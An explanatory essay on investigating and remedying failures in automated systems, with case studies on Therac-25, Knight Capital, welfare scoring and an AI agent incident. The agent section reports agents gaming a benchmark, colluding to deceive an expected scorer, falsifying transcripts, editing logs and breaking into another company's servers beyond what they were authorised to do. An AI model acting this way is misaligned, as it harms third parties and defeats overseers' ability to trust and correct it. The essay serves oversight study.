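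A capable model working against its developer would probably do so where it had an innocent excuse, and it might behave well whenever it recognised a test. The post's researchers expect forensics to work on powerful systems but not on superintelligent ones. They think a weaker investigator can still learn a lot about a stronger agent by putting it through many slightly different situations. Forensics is also slow, which limits it to the few incidents that look most serious.

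### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's servers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest independent account of the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research.

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a target program. Each task names a flaw the agent must use, and the agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into through the named flaw. They hadn't intended this. An agent given one of those tasks could only give up or cheat.

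There were signs of trouble beforehand. By 26 June, agents were leaving each other messages in a shared internal software store, and one of them had gained full control of it. On 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated and switched to a fresh copy of the store on 6 July, which erased every message in the old one. The repair was sensible, but it destroyed evidence from the period when the agents began to cooperate. Wijk and colleagues later saw one transcript from before 6 July.

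OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help in the new store. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using the message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part and posted over 70,000 messages and files.

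Within hours the agents had also worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts for how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents spent the next days trying to deceive the scorer they expected. Hundreds of them worked on this together, with a few assigning work to the rest.

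The attack grew out of that project. Some agents tried to get private data held by Hugging Face that might show how the scorer worked. When one of them got into the company's systems on 11 July, hundreds of others stopped their other work and joined in. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours, more than 90 per cent took part. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons nobody has explained, and on 13 July Hugging Face shut out the rest.

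### What OpenAI allowed the investigators to ask

METR published a post on 28 July about what an independent inquiry into an agent's behaviour should cover. The next day, METR agreed terms with OpenAI for an inquiry into seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's post, and OpenAI asked for the other.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI said it did not intend to release, and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cyber safeguards switched off for the test |
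| What were their instructions? | To complete ExploitGym tasks using only the named flaw; later, requests from other agents |
| What did they do, and in what order? | They moved from sharing ways to cheat to attacking Hugging Face, over about four days |
| What was their reasoning? | Mostly that the attack might reveal how the scorer worked |
| Did they conceal their actions? | Often from automated checks, rarely from people |
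| Did they collaborate? | Yes, on a large scale |
| Did the test itself contribute? | Yes, chiefly through its impossible tasks |

METR had also asked in its post whether such behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and could be corrected. OpenAI and the investigators left out all three questions. They also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

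Investigators can use transcripts and interviews to establish what happened and what the agents wrote about it. The excluded questions require other kinds of access. Investigators need transcripts from other tests and other months to look for a wider pattern, new runs of the model in new situations to find out whether the agents would have gone further, and checkpoints and training records to answer the question about training. Under OpenAI's terms, the investigators could therefore describe the behaviour in detail but had little chance to explain it. OpenAI added only one question about causes, and it concerned a test written by other people.

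OpenAI also chose a narrow range of dates, 26 June to 13 July. Agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after that period. Nearly all the evidence Wijk and colleagues saw dated from 7 July or later.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators kept the right to describe the terms and to say whether OpenAI had cut anything important without an agreed description. They said it had not. Their private version contained over 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the internal model was trained and used. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

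### Three visits

OpenAI first offered the investigators two days on its premises. They arrived on the evening of 29 July and started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received another 200 or so, along with a full copy of the message board late on the last day. They wrote in their draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions from this material, and OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August.

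On the second visit they tested whether their transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and at first they could trace only three of those to a transcript they held. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. It then collected a larger set with a simple search for every agent that had used the message board.

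The third visit, on 15 and 16 August, brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators could now trace 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set. Most of the transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, so the investigators put their coverage at just over 90 per cent. They also learned on this visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records, which they would have missed if the inquiry had ended after the two days OpenAI first offered.

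Random sampling of this kind should become routine. It takes little work, and investigators can use it to estimate how much they are missing without having to trust whoever selected the evidence. At the waterworks, they could pick 100 doses at random from the pump's own record and check that the controller's log contains each one.

### What the evidence says about motive

The investigators used AI assistants to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. Ninety-seven agents mentioned information about the scorer or access to it, 89 were looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts, and 21 mentioned helping the other agents. When the assistants picked one main reason for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. Wijk and colleagues had no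 time to check these labels carefully.

The agents understood what they were allowed to do. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found many such remarks and no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the task. Their behavior counts as misalignment under the forensics post's definition, provided the written reasoning reflects what drove the actions.

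The agents' restraint was uneven, which doesn't fit a simple picture of hostile software. One agent called the attack malicious and refused to join. Another asked on the message board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. A third, which had played a leading part in getting into Hugging Face, vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, but none did, in some cases because they saw no way to reach one.

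Many agents also took risks that could benefit only others. After pressure from other agents, some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own task. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain this behavior. That explanation is probably the most important lead in the report for anyone choosing a remedy, but the investigators couldn't pursue it because training was outside their scope.

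All this evidence belongs to the first step of model forensics. The reasons come from the agents' own writing, and the investment email experiments show that such reasons can look sincere and appear often without having the largest effect. To explain the attack, investigators need the kind of test that the researchers ran on Kimi. They could give the agents only solvable tasks, or tell them that nobody would read their transcripts, and count how many still looked for a way to cheat. Giving the agents a clearly marked way to contact a human would show whether they had stayed silent because they lacked one. If the attacks stopped once the tasks were solvable, better tests might be enough, although customers will also give agents impossible tasks.

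### Falsified records and unreliable assistants

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained entries that misreported the agent's actions or their results. The agents were practising ways to deceive the scorer. The investigators found only small, obvious examples. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but couldn't rule them out because well-made false entries are hard to detect.

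Agents also tried to edit the logs they could reach. This didn't affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately. But OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents changed the messages in any way that mattered, but they can't rule it out.

The transcripts were also far too long for the investigators to read in full. Many ran to millions of tokens. At an average of two million each, they would take one person about 65 years to read full time. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that had supplied about 5 per cent of the agents, do most of the reading. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and they could check only parts of it. One assistant overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between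 two sets of transcripts.

The assistants' sympathy for the agents was a subtler problem. In one case, an agent submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the assistant that summarised the episode didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second assistant, asked to review the summary, suggested that it might have exaggerated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators noticed no outright lies but weren't confident that they would have caught any.

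The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable, because simple searches and random samples support them. The findings about deception are weaker. "Rarely from people" means that the model that reviewed the transcripts, which tended to read the agents charitably, rarely reported such deception. Having a second model from a different developer review the same transcripts would have been a useful check. People should also have read a random sample of the transcripts in full.

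### The model that nobody could run

The investigators could not run the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. A note in the report quotes the company as saying that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model "from research access" after the incident.

OpenAI could have put the model in sealed custody and still allowed replays. There is a reasonable case for locking away a model that has organised an attack on another company, but preserving it does little for an inquiry that can't run it. Encryption implies that OpenAI still has the weights, so the lost experiments could still take place. Replays with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available, might have tested some explanations, though a result for 5 per cent of the agents may not hold for the rest.

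Critics of the terms complained that the team was too small, that the scope was too narrow, and that OpenAI chose both the dates and the questions. They also objected that the investigators couldn't run the main model and that a model involved in the attack had analysed the evidence. Some said nobody should call the inquiry independent when OpenAI could edit the report and decide whether to invite its authors again. A few thought the investigators should have withdrawn publicly rather than lend their names to it.

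The investigators answer part of this in their report. OpenAI brought them in during its own investigation, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, answered their questions and invited them back when they found gaps. They regard this as a strong precedent. They also admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions on the seven questions.

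That admission is to their credit, and it is also the critics' best evidence. Even an honest investigator has a reason to soften a sentence if they need to be invited back, and a public board that could demand evidence would not. But withdrawing would have been a mistake. Although Hugging Face published its own timeline of the break-in, OpenAI held the agents' transcripts. Without these three people, the public would have had only OpenAI's word for what the transcripts contained, and OpenAI would have had less reason to collect the larger set. The critics are right on the narrower point that the report can't show whether the model is safe to use again or what in its training should change, and OpenAI shouldn't cite it as if it could.

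METR agreed in September 2026 to conduct an inquiry at Anthropic as well but does not appear to have published findings yet. Whether METR can run the models involved and change their circumstances one at a time will matter more than how many days it spends on site.

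## When should a faulty component be removed?

If investigators trace the overdoses to the filter, the waterworks may want to remove it. The developer could do that in an afternoon, without working out how to build a better one. Anyone could check that the filter was gone, including a regulator who couldn't judge a redesigned one. Removing it would also prevent it from passing on more false readings.

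Removing a faulty component usually has some advantages over repairing it. But removal makes the water safer only if the component helped cause the failure, engineers can separate it from the rest of the system, and nothing else depends on it.

The filter probably fails the third condition. It is there to block the sensor's false spikes, which would otherwise go straight to the dose model. The model was also trained on filtered readings, so raw ones would differ from its training data. A component can cause one kind of failure and still do a job the system needs. Boeing, for example, redesigned and kept the flight-control function implicated in the two 737 MAX crashes.

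### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the history from lawsuits and regulators' files.

The machine treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. For electrons, it used a weak beam, which magnets spread out. For X-rays, it used a beam about 100 times stronger, which struck a target and then passed through a cone that absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive a concentrated beam.

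An older model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. Before the first accident, AECL had left many of them out of the Therac-25 because they duplicated checks that its software could make.

In July 1985 the machine stopped five seconds into a patient's treatment in Hamilton, Ontario, and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, which was normal practice, and the machine stopped again. The operator kept doing this until the fifth pause, when the machine shut down completely. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads (an older unit of radiation dose), compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

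AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault. They suspected one of the three switches that signalled the turntable's position to the computer, and found that a single bad switch could produce an ambiguous signal. They changed the design so that any one switch could fail without giving the computer a wrong position, and had the software check that the turntable was moving properly. The weakness was real and worth fixing, but nobody had shown that it caused the overdose. AECL told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause of the accident".

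AECL nevertheless told hospitals that the change had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. The course notes *The Therac-25 Incidents* suggest that AECL may have left out the software and multiplied the small chance of a switch failure by the chances of other safeguards failing, as if these failures were independent.

AECL claimed that repairing the switch had made the machine 100,000 times safer. That could be true only if all other causes combined, including software errors, had accounted for no more than one part in 100,000 of the original overdose risk, and AECL had no evidence that this was so. If the switch had accounted for half of the risk, for example, a perfect repair would only have halved it.

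Others wanted broader changes. Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make the machine end treatment after a dose fault, so that operators couldn't continue by pressing a key. AECL instead reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate device to check the turntable's position, but AECL did not install one at the time.

### Four more overdoses

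In December 1985 a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip during treatment on a modified machine. The hospital's staff considered chemotherapy as a possible cause and even X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. Leveson and Turner report that the staff did not believe the machine had overdosed her because AECL had told them how much safer it now was. The claim about the switch was therefore harmful in itself, because it led the staff away from the real cause.

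The next overdose came in March 1986 at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. The operator had typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons, and used the up-arrow key to go back and correct it. The software could miss a correction made during the eight seconds or so that the machine took to set its magnets. When this happened, the machine set up the turntable for electrons but kept some of the settings for X-rays. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day but could not reproduce the error, and the centre put it back into use on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction with another patient, who also received an overdose, and both men died of their overdoses.

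Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, then worked with the operator to repeat what she had done. They found that the error appeared only if she edited the entry quickly. After some practice, Hager could produce it whenever he wanted. This was much better evidence of a cause than AECL ever had for the switch, because Hager could make the fault appear or disappear by changing only the editing speed.

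AECL's first response was a letter on 15 April telling hospitals to disable the up-arrow key by removing its cap and fixing its contacts open with insulating tape. This was easy to do, and operators lost only some convenience, since they could still re-enter the whole prescription. It was a reasonable stopgap, although the FDA objected that the letter explained neither the defect nor the danger.

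But the key was only the trigger for one software error. In January 1987, another patient in Yakima may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the intended 86 because of a different error. While the machine was setting up, the software repeatedly added one to a counter and checked the turntable whenever the counter was not zero. The counter could not exceed 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at one of those moments. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April from complications of the overdose.

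According to AECL's quality assurance manager, changes planned after the Tyler accidents would also have prevented the second Yakima overdose, but AECL had not installed them nine months later. They included a circuit to shut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse, which would work even if nobody knew which error had produced the pulse. After the Yakima overdose, the FDA and the Canadian authorities had AECL tell hospitals to stop routine treatment. AECL's final plan also added a device to monitor the turntable independently and a lock to stop the beam if the turntable was out of place.

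The closest thing to a controlled comparison is the older Therac-20, which contained the same software error that killed the two men in Tyler. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on a Therac-20, fuses blew and breakers tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class arrived. A physicist there eventually traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions. The machine's protective circuits had blocked the beam each time, so the error was only a nuisance.

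Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing each software error as it was found did not make the Therac-25 safe, since "there will always be another bug". Adding a protection therefore often improves safety more than removing the latest faulty part, provided the protection is independent. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years later, Leveson warns that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. The waterworks would have the same problem if its new sensor check ran in the same program as the filter.

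### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

AECL had months to think about its remedy, but engineers at Knight Capital, a US brokerage that handled about a tenth of the country's share trading, had minutes. The main public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

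Knight's automated router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter that stopped it once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, because nobody was using it.

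In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work.

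On the morning of 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades involving 397 million shares. Knight lost over $460 million.

The engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They had reason to suspect the new code, which had gone into use that morning, and they uninstalled it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. But incoming orders still carried the flag, and without the new code, the flag started Power Peg on those servers as well. The SEC found that the removal made the problem worse, though it didn't estimate how much of the loss the removal caused.

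The removal did not meet two of the conditions. The engineers had not shown that the new code was the faulty part, and the orders arriving that morning depended on it. They needed to cut the router's connection to the market, which would have stopped the trading whatever the cause. Knight would have lost a morning's business, but that would have cost far less than losing $10 million a minute. The SEC said that Knight needed clear guidance for its technical staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

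Knight's case is also a good argument for removing components. If the company had deleted Power Peg when it stopped using it in 2003, the flag could not have started it. Unused parts are often the best candidates for removal, because the people in charge can remove them on a quiet day, test the result and check every machine. The equivalent for a software agent is a password or tool permission left over from an earlier task.

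Knight also had a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised these changes as too narrow, because Knight had not asked whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. Removing a faulty component can be too narrow in the same way, even when it is the right component to remove.

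### Removing a behaviour from a learned model

Engineers could at least identify Power Peg as a separate piece of code. Behaviour in a learned model usually can't be isolated this way. If the waterworks' dose model has learned to order too much chlorine in cold, clear water, no single weight produces that error, and the weights involved also help set the dose on ordinary days. Deleting a group of them could therefore damage behaviour that the waterworks wants to keep.

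Developers instead train the model further until the behaviour stops appearing. Researchers call this unlearning when the aim is to make a model lose particular knowledge or behaviour. The term can be misleading, because a model that has stopped showing a behaviour may still be capable of it.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, deliberately made models faulty and then tested several methods of removing the faults. They taught one group of models to cheat on multiple-choice questions. If the prompt included a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim about what a senior researcher had said, these models usually chose that answer. The table gives some of the results for Qwen3-4B, the smaller of their two models.

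| Method | Cheating rate | Correct without a hint | Correct with a misleading hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the faulty model) | 71.9% | 46.8% | 9.7% |
| Training on honest worked answers | 3.9% | 47.4% | 45.6% |
| Training away from the cheating examples | 0.6% | 39.5% | 0.7% |
| Rewarding correct answers, with no other preparation | 74.8% | 25.1% | 1.3% |
| PEARL, the researchers' own method | 1.6% | 49.7% | 48.1% |

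The cheating rate is the share of questions on which the model gave the right answer without a hint but switched to the planted wrong answer when it saw one. Training away from the cheating examples gave the lowest cheating rate, but the model then answered almost no questions correctly when a hint was present, so it had stopped cheating without starting to work out the answers. On the larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, the same method still left a cheating rate of 44.7 per cent.

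PEARL takes saved examples of the model cheating, cuts each one off partway through, has the model continue from there, and rewards the model for recovering. The model therefore practises correcting a mistake it has already begun, which ordinary training may rarely let it do.

He and colleagues also checked whether the bad behaviour came back after more training, either on the original bad examples or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning problems. PEARL held up best in most of these tests. But when they gave the smaller cheating model a lot more training on cheating, the simpler method of training on honest answers held up better. A waterworks asking for the best removal method would therefore need to specify the model and the later training.

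### When removed behaviour comes back

Several other studies report that unlearning is easy to undo. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a case where training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of a model's hazardous abilities. It also reports the conclusion that current unlearning methods mostly obscure knowledge, much as ordinary safety training does.

Researchers can test whether knowledge is hidden or gone by splitting it in half. They train the model to lose both halves, then teach it one again and ask about the other. A model that had lost the second half should do badly on it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites work by Deeb and Roger in which leading unlearning methods showed recovery rates above 88 per cent. The paper proposes a method that also alters less prominent features of the model's internal representations,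 which later training tends not to change.

In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), models regained nearly all their score on a test of hazardous biology after 200 steps of further training. For the older methods, even training on ordinary encyclopaedia text was enough to cause this. The paper's own method resisted the encyclopaedia text better, but not related biology papers. It takes little compute, so a developer that still controls the weights can reapply it after each round of training. Once the weights are public, the developer can't do this for other people's copies.

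A behaviour may also survive, without any further training, in situations that the tests don't cover. Earlier research had found that training a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked at ways of correcting this, including training the affected models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The models could then pass the standard tests, but still gave harmful answers if a prompt resembled the original coding tasks.

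The researchers measured a similar effect when they mixed the good and bad examples from the start. GPT-4o trained on a mix containing 20 per cent insecure code gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of standard questions. The rate was 22.3 per cent when the instructions asked it to answer in a Python template. In another experiment, they trained models on ordinary recipes plus some poisonous fish recipes. One model gave no harmful answers to someone bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7 per cent of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip.

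Dubiński and colleagues describe their setup as small and artificial. They also note that the corrections they tested reduced harmful answers even when the triggers were present, so a developer may still want to use them. But an investigator needs to test a retrained dose model under the conditions that accompanied the fault, such as cold, clear water during pipe flushing, and not just on a typical week.

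*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), however, found that agents' safety training largely survived later training to make them more helpful. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compared a model trained to show beneficial traits with the same model before that training. After harmful training, scores on three broad tests fell by 0.36, 0.46 and 0.27 for the model without the beneficial training, and by 0.08, 0.07 and 0.16 for the model with it. The paper calls this result preliminary, and the comparison can't show whether the beneficial traits caused the smaller drops or whether any large amount of reinforcement learning would have had the same effect.

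Both papers studied good behaviour that developers had trained in beforehand, which is a different task from removing an existing fault. They suggest that durability depends on the training method, so some trained corrections may last. But a low failure rate on the day of the repair does not prove that the fault has been removed.

At the waterworks, the dose model retrained to test the cause can also replace the faulty one. Because it was trained from the beginning without the misleading weeks of data, it can't have learned the fault from them, but it might have learned the same fault from other data or developed a new one. It will need testing like any other replacement.

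### Removing a tool or a permission

It is usually far easier to remove a component from the software around a model than from the model itself. If an agent has deleted a customer's files, the operator can revoke the password that gave it access to them. The customer's server will then reject the agent's requests, regardless of how the agent reasons or was trained.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), a position paper, explains why training is a poor substitute. An action can be fine for one user and forbidden for another, depending on what each has authorised. If that information isn't in the agent's input, training can only teach the agent to look for signs that often accompany permission. The paper also cites a case in which a model with extra safety training behaved less safely than the original. It is harder to accept the paper's broader claim that such training is structurally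 incapable of producing safe actions, since a developer could include the user's permissions in the input. But even an agent that can read its permissions may ignore them, and cancelling its password would still block its access.

Removing a tool blocks one route to a harmful result but can leave others open. An agent that has lost its "delete file" tool can still delete files if it can run operating system commands. OpenAI's agents had no authorised way to talk to one another, so they communicated through an internal software store. Before relying on a removal, an engineer should list every route to the harmful result and try each one with the agent's own credentials.

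The third condition also matters here. An agent may use a seemingly unnecessary permission to save a backup or report an error. A separate learned module, such as a program that screens the agent's inputs, may be hard to do without even if it is easy to disconnect, because the rest of the system was designed to use its output, as the dose model relies on the filter.

### Four options at the waterworks

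The waterworks can compare its options by counting the overdoses under each. Suppose its investigators find that three of the four overdoses happened because the filter kept using an old reading, and the other because the dose model misjudged a good reading. They replay the trial's 2,000 hours with two different changes, simulating the treatment line once the new doses differ from the recorded ones.

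The first change is to remove the filter. This eliminates the three overdoses the filter caused, but false spikes from the sensor now reach the dose model and cause nine new ones. The total is ten overdoses, including one caused by the dose model's own mistake.

The second change keeps the filter and adds a sensor check. The works already has another chlorine sensor further along the pipe, which the controller doesn't use. If both sensors show a sudden change, the check passes the new reading on at once. If they disagree, it holds the dose steady and calls the operator. In replay, this prevents the three overdoses caused by the filter but not the one caused by the dose model.

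For comparison, the works recorded 40 overdoses in 40,000 hours of manual dosing. The last two columns of the table give one-sided 95 per cent bounds, which show how low or high the true rate could reasonably be, given the small number of overdoses.

| Option | Overdoses counted | Per 10,000 hours | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller as in the trial | 4 in 2,000 hours | 20 | 7 | 46 |
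| Filter removed | 10 in 2,000 hours of replay | 50 | 27 | 85 |
| Sensor check added | 1 in 2,000 hours of replay | 5 | 0.3 | 24 |
| Manual dosing | 40 in 40,000 hours | 10 | 8 | 13 |

The figures are enough to reject removing the filter, because even the lower bound for removal, 27, is about twice the upper bound for manual dosing. Yet someone who only wanted to get rid of the faulty part would have removed the filter.

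The overdose rate with the sensor check appears to be half that of manual dosing, but the figure of 5 per 10,000 hours rests on a single overdose in 2,000 hours. The upper bound on the true rate comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent events occur by chance at a steady average rate. If the true average is *m* overdoses per 2,000 hours, the chance of seeing none or one is e^(−m) × (1 + m). That chance falls to 5 per cent when *m* is about 4.74. Multiplying by five gives a bound of about 24 per 10,000 hours, well above the rate for manual dosing.

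By the same formula, if the controller with the check were only as good as the operators, the expected number of overdoses in 2,000 hours would be two, and the chance of none or one would be about 41 per cent. So the result is quite likely even if the controller with the check is no better than manual dosing. With one overdose in about 4,750 hours, the upper bound would fall to 10.

By the same reasoning, the trial hasn't quite proved that the original controller is worse than the operators. A system as good as the operators would have four or more overdoses in 2,000 hours about 14 per cent of the time. The works should still keep the controller switched off, because the operators have a long, known record and the burden of proof is on the replacement. The bounds may also be too narrow. Overdoses that come in clusters, for instance during a spring flood, carry less information than the same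 number spread evenly over the year.

Replay is also biased in favor of the sensor check. The engineer designed it after studying the three overdoses it prevents, so it was almost bound to do well on them. Replay can't test how the check would handle problems that didn't occur in those 2,000 hours, such as the same dirt fouling both sensors. A fairer test would use readings the engineer hasn't seen, perhaps from another waterworks, and false readings invented by somebody who had no part in the design. Removing the filter had the same advantage in replay, since the works proposed it in response to the same overdoses, but it still did badly.

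The works should test other remedies too. A stricter dose limit when the water is clear could have stopped all four overdoses, including the one the sensor check missed. Like the Therac-25's shutdown circuit, it would limit the harm from faults that nobody has identified yet.

### A rule for choosing

The first step is to restrict or suspend the controller, without altering or removing its components while it is still acting. The restriction can be narrow if a full stop would hurt people who depend on the system. In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer limits how often most customers can use a model but exempts emergency services and other critical users it approved in advance.

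Investigators should next test the removal on a copy. They should replay the recorded failures with and without the part, then replay a long period of normal operation to find out what else the part was doing. For a learned behaviour, they should repeat the test after further training and under conditions like those that first produced the fault. If they can't make the failure appear and disappear by changing the suspected part, they haven't shown that it is the cause, and nobody should announce that the system is safer.

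They should then compare the result with the best available alternative, which may be a redesign, an added safeguard or the old manual method. Comparing it only with the failed system sets too low a standard, because almost any change can look like an improvement right after four overdoses.

Removing an unused part, or a permission that an agent's task doesn't require, needs less testing. The engineer can remove it after checking that nothing uses it, then confirm that it is gone from every machine. In other cases, if the evidence doesn't favour one option over the others, the works should continue manual dosing while it collects more evidence, and keep the filter and its settings so that engineers can restore them.

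## When should the whole system be withdrawn?

Repairs don't always work. Suppose the waterworks adds the sensor check and tightens the dose limit, but the controller still overdoses the water more often than the operators do. At some point the waterworks has to stop repairing the controller and take it out of use.

One reason to withdraw the whole system is that it can't do its job safely, even when every part works well. For example, if treated water takes 40 minutes to reach the sensor, the controller will always react late when the waterworks changes its intake. The operators can do better because they know about the change beforehand.

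A system should also be withdrawn if a simpler method does as well. For example, the works could print a table of doses for different levels of cloudiness in the water. If the table and the controller lead to the same number of overdoses, the table is the better choice, because it costs less to supervise and its failures are much easier to investigate.

If investigators can't find the cause, that is a strong reason to withdraw the system when nothing else limits the harm, and a weaker one when an independent device would cut off the pump whatever the cause. The works should set a deadline for an explanation, since the search could otherwise go on for as long as the developer is willing to pay for it.

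The operator may also be unable to supervise the system. The works can test this in a drill by showing false high doses on the screen and counting how many the operator catches in time. If catching enough of them takes a second person on every shift, the controller may no longer save any money.

Finally, the use may be unlawful however accurate the model is, for example because the developer had no right to use the data the model depends on.

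### Smart Check, Amsterdam

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and may pass it to investigators, who can ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a machine-learning model to take over the caseworker's initial check. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project using interviews and city documents. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more errors. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million.

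The city took more care than most. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how each piece of information affects an applicant's score. The model used 15 pieces of information, such as assets and earlier benefits. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can indirectly reveal an applicant's ethnic background. Applications that scored above 0.56 received further scrutiny.

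People still made the decisions after the model flagged an application. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether the application needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third decided on the benefit. The city trained staff not to trust the score too readily. It also assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights, and got approval from its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte.

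The people the model would score opposed it. The city consulted its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, which advised in March 2022 that the project should stop. The council wrote that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data this way was disproportionate. In response, the city removed age and some other variables but continued the project. Webb (2026) suggests in *Why do so many AI tools end up in the AI graveyard?* that involving communities from the outset could be the key to making such tools work. Amsterdam's council improved the model, but the city had no plan for what to do if the council rejected it altogether.

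### The bias tests

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The labels also reflected the judgement of earlier staff, who may have been biased.

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, gives these figures for the first model.

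| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Of those flagged, share flagged wrongly | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Of the whole group, share flagged wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Of those with nothing to investigate, share flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |

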